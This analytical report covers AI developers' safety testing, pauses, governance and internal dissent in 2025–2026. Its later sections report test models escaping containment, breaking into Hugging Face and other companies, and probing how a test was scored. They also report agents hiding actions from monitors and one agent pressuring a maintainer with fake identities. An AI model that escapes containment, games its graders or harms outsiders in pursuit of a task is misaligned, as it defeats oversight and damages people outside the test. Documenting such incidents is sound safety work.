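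This case concerns reporting more than testing. Google says, roughly, that it tested the model thoroughly and published the results late. But for several weeks, people were using the model while outsiders had no way to judge how well Google had tested it. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, agreed in an interview that frequent releases were part of the rivalry with other developers, though she did not give this as the reason for the missing model card. Other developers also published little. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as brief, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model.

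More is now public about who tests Google's models. In October 2026 the UK's AI minister said the AI Security Institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, The Indian Express).

### Outside testers in 2026

Outside testers were still under time pressure in July 2026. Some interviewed for Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* had days to study a new model instead of the weeks they used to have. They often share one connection to the model with other testers, and the developer limits how many requests they can send.

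For example, a test with 500 tasks, ten attempts at each task and 100 requests per attempt would need 500,000 requests. If the developer limits the tester to 50,000 requests a day, the full test would take ten days, and a tester who has the model for only five days would have to drop half of it.

Testing has also become more expensive. The newest models score so highly on many existing cybersecurity tests that the results no longer distinguish between them, and harder tests use more computing power. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request to build a harder version of a popular test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. He would need to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, on a market where the Russian and North Korean governments bid up prices. Twenty flaws, the number of recently published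 ones that OpenAI used to retest Astra, would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran a model on the test.

Competition explains only some of these difficulties. A developer without rivals would also need new tests as its models improved, and would find them expensive. The short testing windows are easier to attribute to competition, since a developer under no pressure to release could allow more days. Axios relied on interviews and gave no industry-wide figures, so it is hard to know how typical these testers' experiences are.

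### Pauses and a withheld release

OpenAI also stopped or slowed some of its work several times in 2026, apparently to its own considerable disadvantage. The table is based on OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and later news reports.

| What OpenAI held back | When | What came before | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running frontier models on research computers where they could execute code or reach the internet | July 2026 | The Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI restarted the work piece by piece under tighter controls |
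| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | The break-in, and early signs of Astra's hacking ability | Training resumed |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold as of 18 August | The same events | OpenAI restarted it on 28 August |
| Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A model in training got internet access | Training resumed after repairs |
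| Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | September | Poor results on refusals and alignment | OpenAI scrapped the release |

OpenAI wrote in August that its stricter standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A significant number of Astra training and evaluation jobs were still waiting for more secure machines, and the company was moving safety and alignment work to them first.

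The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had ended the September pause and restarted training on 1 October. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident behind the pause to 2 September. This is probably an error, because other reports give 20 September, which fits the length of the pause.

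OpenAI used the 11-day training pause to test whether teams of AI agents could break out of their restricted environments, and some did. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI said it then fixed the weaknesses. In a separate review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another evaluator, had found flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

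Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training environments in August.

The pauses show that a leading developer can stop important work for a week or two while its rivals carry on. But each of OpenAI's pauses followed an incident, an alarming test result or both, so they are better evidence of how OpenAI reacts to a visible failure than of how much it tests when nothing has gone wrong. A pause in training also may not delay a release by the same amount. OpenAI released Astra in September, the month after it announced the two-week pause, and outsiders cannot tell when it would have released Astra without the pause.

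OpenAI's decision to stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over unsatisfactory behaviour is stronger evidence that competition does not always override safety concerns. LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* reports that Tom Duff Gordon, an OpenAI vice-president, told British MPs that the model "didn't refuse enough" and had not made enough progress on alignment. He called the decision evidence that OpenAI takes safety seriously. The decision may have been easier because OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and because a month of bad news about escaping agents had made another failure especially damaging. Duff Gordon was also speaking to a committee examining the safety of AI agents, which gave him a reason to present the decision favourably.

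### How much rivals explain

Testing can get shorter without getting weaker, because a program can put thousands of prepared requests to a model overnight, a job that might take people weeks. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was building more automated tests to keep up with faster releases, according to Liberal.gr. Automation suits questions that a program can mark better than it suits slow work, such as fine-tuning a model on virology or having a biologist judge whether its advice would work in a laboratory. The claim that OpenAI had not fine-tuned its newer models is therefore better evidence of weaker testing than the number of days spent testing. The delayed open model shows that OpenAI could do this work when it chose to.

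Some gaps in safety come from misjudgement. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A developer with no rivals could make the same mistake, though a less hurried one might have been more likely to notice it.

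The evidence linking a shorter test to a particular rival is strongest for GPT-4o. People familiar with the launch said that OpenAI chose the date because of Google's conference, and the safety team asked for more time and did not get it. OpenAI's denial is the main evidence against this account. The date alone would prove little, since companies often schedule events close together. The evidence is weaker for o3, where it depends on what anonymous sources believed about OpenAI's motives, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where it depends on a general remark about the pace of releases.

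OpenAI's safety policy is more direct evidence that rivals' behaviour matters to the company. Since April 2025 it has allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. OpenAI may not have used this option, but it evidently expected that a less careful rival might affect its standards.

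Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has argued that developers have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace. The pauses of 2026 partly support him, since no law seems to have forced OpenAI to stop. The GPT-4o launch is harder to reconcile with his view, because the launch date took priority when the safety team expected the model to pass and nothing had yet gone wrong in public.

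Former employees of AI companies also described commercial pressures to a British parliamentary committee in 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. They said contracts and financial penalties can discourage staff from raising concerns. If so, journalists have probably heard about only some of the hurried tests. Developers told the same committee they would not release unsafe models, but each developer decides for itself what counts as unsafe.

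Competition probably shortened some of the tests for GPT-4o and may well have shortened some for o3. There is much less evidence that longer testing would have changed the decision to release either model.

### What the spending figures cover

OpenAI introduced a monitoring system after the Hugging Face break-in and published a figure for its cost, which is rare for a safeguard. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of finding something concerning. If staff cannot rule out a false alarm on a serious alert within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity.

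OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% "of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model to produce output, as opposed to adjusting its weights. Constantin's description of the compute overhead as "a fifth of the machine" is accurate only if the machine does nothing except monitored inference. If a developer has 100 units of computing power and uses 30 for monitored inference, monitoring takes another 6 units, or 6% of the total. If it monitors only 10 units, the overhead is 2%. OpenAI did not say in the post how much of its inference the system covers, and it noted that the overhead varies substantially between kinds of training and evaluation.

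The 20% also leaves out most of the resources that safety work uses, including red-teamers' salaries, computing power for capability tests and the research time that OpenAI lost during its pauses. It is not a share of the company's budget. OpenAI produced the estimate itself and mentioned no outside audit. Without comparable figures from earlier years or other developers, even an accurate figure would be weak evidence of whether competition had reduced spending on safety.

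## Who decides inside the company

OpenAI's leadership decides whether to release a model. The people who test the model report their results to a group of senior colleagues, who make a recommendation to the leadership, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out this process for three kinds of ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research itself. The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI handles smaller harms by other means.

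### From test results to release

Suppose OpenAI wants to release a new model that may be good at hacking. Staff choose a score that would suggest a dangerous level of ability, then run automated tests. They put the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The group considers both the scores and how far to trust the tests. It can then decide whether the model has reached the High or Critical level, or ask for slower and more expensive work, such as red-teaming by human experts.

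If the model is at High, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against them, the evidence that those safeguards work, and the risk that remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject any of these recommendations, so it can release a model even if the group finds the safeguards inadequate.

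The board's Safety and Security Committee ranks above the leadership. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become independent under Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee is the only body in this procedure that can overrule the chief executive, and together with the full board it can delay a release until the company resolves a safety concern.

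How useful that power is depends on what the committee is told. Company leaders, whose decisions the committee is supposed to check, brief it on the safety tests for major releases. An executive who wants to keep a launch date has some reason to play down a worrying result. The committee also meets representatives of the safety and security teams, who give it a second source of information but work for the same executives.

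### Who can stop a training run

OpenAI's framework mostly concerns releases, but it also covers training in a few situations. During development, OpenAI requires safeguards for a Critical model and suitable protection against theft for a High model. It also commits to testing a checkpoint partway through training if its forecasts suggest that the model could already be dangerous.

OpenAI's 2023 draft required a test at least every time "effective" training compute doubled, according to *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a forum post from the time. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in method. A model trained with 16 times the effective compute of its predecessor would have needed at least four rounds of tests. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI instead decides whether a test during training is necessary and picks the checkpoint.

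The strongest rule on training applies at the Critical level, where OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards adequate for a model at that level. It had not specified them in April 2025, when it had no such model and expected to update the framework before it had one.

OpenAI determined on 7 August 2026 that its Astra model might have Critical hacking abilities. On 18 August, it was still promising to revise its Preparedness Framework. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that much of the framework dated back to 2023. Meanwhile, OpenAI continued the Astra training and evaluation jobs that met its new security requirements and paused the others.

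OpenAI could argue that these requirements were the missing safeguards, so the rule no longer required a complete halt. A critic could answer that the company was writing the standard while already working on the model it was meant to govern. OpenAI described the requirements only in general terms, so outsiders could do little to check them. The episode shows that even a rule as simple as "halt" leaves much to the judgment of the people who apply it.

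Staff can stop a run in an emergency. OpenAI's monitoring system sends its most serious alerts to the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot quickly rule out a false alarm. IT之家 reports that OpenAI has also built a "Control Room", which can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of a command to stop. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if the researchers did not build a way to stop the job.

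This power covers a model that seems to be breaking out of containment. It doesn't obviously cover a researcher who thinks a training run is a bad idea, for example because each of the last three checkpoints was a little less honest than the one before. That researcher has to persuade someone more senior.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a newer procedure that requires a model to pass one safety review before internal deployment and another before public release. During the research stage, when OpenAI is least sure how the model will behave, it relies mostly on containment and monitoring. It relies more on the model's alignment later, when the model has access to more systems.

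OpenAI is vaguer here about who checks the result than it is in the framework. Its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee, so a determination could go unchecked by either body.

### The safety case for continuing a run

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines on safety cases are more specific about who has to agree. They cover technical safeguards, how the company runs training, and the investigation of incidents in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. Mowshowitz goes through them in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, an issue of his AI newsletter.

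Much of the technical part concerns what training might teach by accident. Suppose a model practises fixing software, and an automatic grader gives it full marks whenever the program passes a set of checks. A model that deletes the checks also gets full marks, so training will strengthen that habit. Under the guidelines, staff should therefore review the training tasks, the graders and what went wrong in earlier runs. They should also measure alignment with separate tests, including worst-case ones, and track whether the model recognises or games them.

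The guidelines also tell developers not to train on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. If training penalises a model for writing that it plans to cheat, the model may stop writing this down and cheat anyway. The monitors would then lose one of their best sources of evidence.

Staff should record their dissents and hold "pre-mortems", in which they imagine that a project has failed and work out why. The company should be able to pause a training run and go back to an earlier checkpoint. After an incident, it should look for the root cause and publish what it finds.

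At OpenAI, the research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist approve the run. If all three approvals are required, each of them can block it. That would be a real change for the Head of Safety, because the Preparedness Framework gives safety staff an advisory role in most decisions. But all three are senior managers at the company that wants the finished model. Mowshowitz would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that one layer of management doesn't hold all the vetoes. He would also count any attempt by a model to do something forbidden as an incident, even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up.

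According to Feakins and colleagues, the British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and engineers in that and other industries develop them from the start of a project until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI researchers for writing safety cases mainly about deployment, which amounts to arguing that a model is safe because nobody has found anything wrong with it. An aircraft is safe to fly because of the choices engineers made throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the evidence for its safety. OpenAI's guidelines partly meet this criticism because they ask for the argument during training, while there is still time to change it.

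Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which people fill in a safety case to justify a decision already made. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, thinks this is likely to happen with AI. He argues that nobody knows how to make a compelling case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous, so the people judging the case will have to rely on unprincipled judgement while under heavy pressure to continue. The company may then carry on dangerously with an approved safety case.

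The arrangement Westover criticised was stricter than OpenAI's, because outside auditors could make a company stop. His point about pressure is stronger when the company's own executives decide. He also objects that waiting for a safety case to fail may leave it too late to stop, and compares this to a driver who plans to brake only at the edge of a cliff. That is a fair objection to relying on safety cases alone, but a written case with recorded dissents could still make a careless decision harder to take and much easier to trace afterwards, provided someone outside the chain of approval can read it.

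### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's frontier safety policy is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind's is called the Frontier Safety Framework. Feakins and colleagues report that both companies have included safety cases in these policies.

*All the lab's AI safety plans* compares AI companies' plans from 2025. Under its plan, Anthropic took high-risk cases to its board and to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board and has no financial stake in the company. For the risk that a model pursues its own goals, Anthropic planned to write an argument identifying the most immediate dangers and explaining how the company had reduced them to an acceptable level.

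At Google DeepMind, a test score above an "alert threshold" leads to a response plan, which a corporate body such as the AGI Safety Council or the Responsibility and Safety Council must review and approve. This gives the councils more formal power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which only recommends a plan. Their actual power depends on who sits on them and how easily those members can refuse the company's leaders.

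In an early comparison of the three companies' policies, METR found that each set conditions for halting development as well as deployment if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic has since weakened its rule. Version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped a pledge to pause development whenever the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported the change that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The new version relies more on published plans for future safeguards and on regular risk reports.

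| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Mostly its own staff | Mostly its own staff | Mostly its own staff |
| Who decides | Leadership, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Leadership, with high-risk cases going to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Internal councils approve the response plan |
| Who can veto | The board and its safety committee can delay a release, and senior managers approve training runs under the September guidelines | The board, in cases that reach it | A council, by refusing to approve the plan |
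| Whether the policy covers training | Yes at Critical, and at chosen checkpoints below it. The September guidelines cover every frontier reinforcement learning run | Yes, but the promise to pause no longer holds when Anthropic lacks a significant lead | Yes, in the early version, which had conditions for halting development |

The entries on who decides and who can veto at Anthropic and Google DeepMind follow the 2025 plans, and either company may have changed its procedure since. In all three columns, those with a veto work for the company or sit on its governing bodies.

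### When a rival is less careful

OpenAI and Anthropic both have safety policies with provisions that depend on what their competitors do. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has a model at the High or Critical level without comparable protection. It must also announce the change, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to show that they are.

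The reasoning is that a careless rival limits how much good OpenAI's own safeguards can do. Suppose a rival's unprotected model helps 100 attackers a year. If OpenAI relaxes its safeguards and 20 of them switch to its model, there are still 100 attackers. But OpenAI's model might also help 15 people who could not have used the rival's, perhaps because it was harder to operate, which would raise the total to 115. OpenAI would have to estimate that increase in advance, and it would also decide whether the increase is meaningful.

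The requirement that OpenAI keep stronger protections than the rival is meant to prevent a race to the bottom. It stops OpenAI from matching the least careful developer, but OpenAI's minimum still depends on that developer's protections. If protection were scored out of ten, and OpenAI normally scored 8 and the rival 3, OpenAI could drop to 4 and still meet the requirement. Only its own judgement about overall risk would prevent such a large cut.

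Rivals also affect OpenAI's decisions in a less visible way. When the Safety Advisory Group considers whether the safeguards for an ordinary release are sufficient, one factor is the "baseline risk" from other companies' models and their safeguards. OpenAI does not require itself to announce anything about this part of the review. A competitor with weak safeguards could therefore make a release look more acceptable without OpenAI formally lowering its requirements.

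Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. A reasonable argument for this change is that if several companies are level and only the most careful one stops, the others take the lead and the world gets the same systems from less careful developers.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a related case for staying at the frontier, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei argues that how companies build powerful AI matters a great deal because many of them can build it. He says Anthropic can show that responsible practices are feasible, and that competitors will copy them to attract staff and customers. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and that those companies almost always become more interested in a practice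 once a few people have cited it. He also says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a large part of its lead for the sake of its mission.

Mowshowitz replies that a company that races to set a good example also encourages the others to race. He thinks Anthropic's standards are far too low to justify this, and points out that Amodei accepts that a company can set an example from second place. He also thinks Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

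A promise to pause matters most when a company is level with its rivals, because that is when it has the strongest reason to carry on. Anthropic withdrew its promise for that situation. It may still choose to pause, and it did pause some of its riskier training environments in August 2026, six months after the change. But that decision rested on the company's own judgement, with no standing promise for anyone to hold it to.

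The two policies also differ in how easily outsiders can tell that a rival has influenced a company's safety decisions. OpenAI has to announce a formal reduction in its safeguards. A company that carries on when it might have paused has nothing to announce, so the public may never learn that its managers considered stopping.

### Whether staff can object

Any OpenAI employee can report a possible violation of the Preparedness Framework, and the company promises to investigate. Employees can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, although OpenAI may withhold very sensitive details. They can therefore find out if leadership rejected a recommendation, which most people outside the company cannot do. The framework gives employees no power to delay a release.

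Staff have also objected publicly. Korbak, Wang and Balesni report in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, which asked the US government to pace AI development. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and published his reasons in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule, and said that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with backup systems that catch human mistakes. OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

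Robinson's complaint is hard to check from outside the company, but he knew the launch process well, and his complaint fits the accounts of hurried testing in 2024 and 2025. If he is right, adding another review or signature will not help much unless people have time to do the work it requires.

#### The Preparedness team

OpenAI's 2023 draft framework, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, gave a dedicated Preparedness team the job of examining the limits of what models can do, running the evaluations and compiling the reports. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the company's models broke into Hugging Face.

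Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, relayed the newspaper's account that senior people in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological risk and cybersecurity. According to that account, nobody appeared to have lost a job, and the company described the change as streamlining ahead of selling shares to the public. Constantin was concerned that no single team now had a complete view of the risks.

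OpenAI denied the report the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its story. Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, added the denial to the top of her article and admitted it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

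Both accounts describe senior people in charge of separate subjects, but they differ on whether this arrangement still counts as a Preparedness team. Splitting the work by subject makes sense because biological and hacking risks need different tests, and specialists may do better work among colleagues in their own field. The danger is that no one covers the risks that cross subjects. For example, OpenAI acknowledges in the framework that a model that can hack its way out of a test environment makes the safeguards against every other risk less reliable.

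OpenAI says Jain and the Safety Advisory Group still see all the subjects together. Whether that is enough depends on how much detail reaches them, which neither account describes. The report is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI reduced its safety work, and somewhat better evidence that the company now relies more on one executive, since the Head of Safety also helps approve training runs under the September guidelines.

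#### The three researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went further than this.

All three had been close to the company's main safety work. Wang had helped lead the programme on safety cases, and Balesni worked on alignment evaluations. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside group, when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

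The dismissed researchers published an open letter to the OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory body. They wrote that they had acted within the working norms of the time, and that OpenAI had encouraged staff to draw on the expertise of independent safety organisations. They argued that if staff could be suddenly dismissed for conduct that was normal a month earlier, everyone at the company would have to guess what was allowed. Mowshowitz reports that the researchers believe OpenAI dismissed them for their safety advocacy and that the stated reasons were a pretext.

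OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. They said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, along with a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They did not say what this breach was, explaining that the company generally keeps employment matters private. They denied that OpenAI had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and praised the three researchers for their willingness to challenge ideas.

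Some of the evidence supports OpenAI. All three researchers had publicly criticised AI development while they worked there, and Korbak had written that he was "quite unhappy" with much of what OpenAI did and glad he could say so. Hundreds of their colleagues had signed the petition. OpenAI evidently tolerated a lot of open disagreement, which makes it less likely that criticism alone led to the dismissals. But OpenAI lost three of its most prominent safety advocates at once and gave outsiders no way to check the more serious charge.

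Both sides may also be partly right. The researchers could have broken a rule on confidential information, and their dismissal could still frighten employees who have done nothing wrong. Being unsure what the rule is could be enough to make employees more careful about whom they talk to, even if they don't believe the researchers' account.

The case also suggests that an OpenAI researcher could say in public that AI might kill everyone and keep the job. Showing an outside expert the test results behind a more specific worry is riskier, but would usually help the expert far more. Companies have legitimate reasons to restrict such results, which may contain trade secrets or instructions for an attack. But if staff may share evidence only with people the leadership has approved, the leadership also controls most of what outsiders can learn about its decisions.

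The board's committee can delay a release and is the only body that can overrule the chief executive, but it learns about problems from executives and from staff who are willing to speak to it. If safety researchers start to keep their doubts to themselves, the committee will find out less, and probably later.

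## When the test itself causes harm

Most of a developer's internal approvals concern release, but a model can harm outsiders long before anyone considers releasing it. In 2026, models being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) attacked real organisations or people who had no part in the tests. All the tests were meant to measure how well a model could hack.

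### The Hugging Face break-in

The largest attack grew out of a test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to find and exploit a flaw in a piece of software. ExploitGym's creators wrote the tasks, but OpenAI decided how to run them. The company explains in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to measure the most its models could do. It also let some models reason for much longer than its products allow.

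ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has solved, and some of those are probably impossible. Impossible tasks matter more when a model doesn't give up easily, and OpenAI had trained the internal research model behind most of the attack to be highly persistent. It looked for other ways to get a passing score. The unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the models discussed with one another.

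OpenAI was also responsible for containment. Its engineers had blocked direct internet access and meant to keep the agents (copies of a model, each working on its own task) separate. But the agents all used the same internal service to install software, so a weakness there could affect all of them. OpenAI had general security alarms on its research network. It had monitored models' written reasoning mostly when employees used them for coding, and less in research.

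Staff noticed signs of trouble three times before the break-in.

| Date (2026) | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reached the internet without permission | Around this time, an internal team noticed unauthorised access and messages between agents |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alarm | On-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that stopping the run was not required |
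| 5 July | The shared service had failed the night before | Responders found that agents had taken control of it, shut it down and repaired it |
| 7 July | | Restarted its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool raised another alarm | Traced it to ExploitGym and began stopping the test |
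| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Recognised the connection and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | Told the public |

In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research reconstructed how the agents behaved. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

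OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions online, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. They already had a way to produce the answers, but expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

The table suggests that information did not reach the people who needed it. Some staff knew in May and June that the agents were exchanging messages, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were unaware of the message board or its significance in early July. Those leaders had the shared service repaired, and testing resumed two days after the shutdown. OpenAI has since promised to specify which teams must take part in a response and who can pause an activity, which suggests that neither was clear enough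 before.

Unclear responsibility therefore explains this failure better than a lack of warning does. A desire to move fast may have contributed to the quick restart, but OpenAI doesn't explain the timing.

Almost everything known about these internal decisions comes from OpenAI. The outside researchers spent six days at the company and took no payment, but the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. METR was satisfied that the report disclosed any removals important to its conclusions, but those conclusions concern what the agents did, not whether the staff on call on 27 June made a reasonable decision.

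Hugging Face discovered the break-in before OpenAI, whose models had caused it. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that they had already been cancelled. OpenAI then quickly told Hugging Face and the public.

### One contractor, several developers

OpenAI itself designed the containment for ExploitGym. In the next group of cases, a contractor called Irregular built the test environments, which made it easier for each side to assume the other had checked them.

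Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but Irregular's test environment was connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 broke into that company's systems and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. In the third incident, an internal research model broke into another organisation's systems but stopped once it concluded the target was real.

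Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. It found three incidents among 141,006 test runs and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

In a follow-up letter, the office of US Rep. Casar objected that the earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months, and that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it. The criticism grew stronger when Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first search had missed.

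The incidents were hard to find by reading transcripts because they involved six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search. A reviewer who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one. A routine containment test before the runs began should have found the open internet connection much more easily. Anthropic acknowledges that careful checks of this kind might have prevented the incidents, and that both companies could have reviewed the logs more thoroughly.

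Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the clash of names to human error. Irregular usually checks that a fictional company does not share its name with a real one, but it missed this little-known website. It also unintentionally left internet access on. Irregular traces the problem to a single test scenario, but Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its first three incidents, so the fault may have been broader than Irregular suggests.

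Time pressure could have contributed. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, which can involve thousands of simulations. But the fault affected tests from at least January, so someone could have found it in the months between jobs. A hurried engineer might leave a connection open once, but this one stayed open because neither company had made sure that someone tested it.

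The two companies dealt with blame differently from Meta, another of Irregular's customers. Anthropic wrote that it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had changed another company's internal systems, according to Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. Meta's spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", in a statement quoted in Willison's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Meta may have been right about the immediate cause, but it had also chosen Irregular and supplied the model.

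Willison (2026) reports that Google later confirmed its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May during a test run by Irregular. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models also compromised outside organisations in tests with Irregular. Sharing a contractor exposed several developers to the same mistakes. It could also have protected them, since an alert after Anthropic's January incident might have prevented the later ones, but nobody had noticed that incident.

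#### Anthropic changes its explanation

At first, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It said the models had believed they were in a simulation because the testers had told them so. After a longer analysis, Anthropic concluded that the models had ignored or misread considerable evidence that the internet was real, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks.

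Anthropic's researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the environment was real. The model wrote that real harm was more likely but kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic does not apply these rates to the real world, because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation.

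This shifts more of the responsibility to Anthropic, which trained the models. A contractor cannot be expected to know that a model will explain away signs of real harm, especially when the developer's own pre-release checks had not revealed this behavior. Isolating the environment from the internet would still have prevented the incidents.

### Internet access on purpose

No contractor was to blame for AISI's own incident in July. AISI deliberately gave models internet access so that they could download tools and work in conditions like a real attacker's. It also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. These choices were common in such tests, and AISI had accepted the risk with earlier models.

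AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Most were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, which tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but admitted that some of the actions had nearly succeeded.

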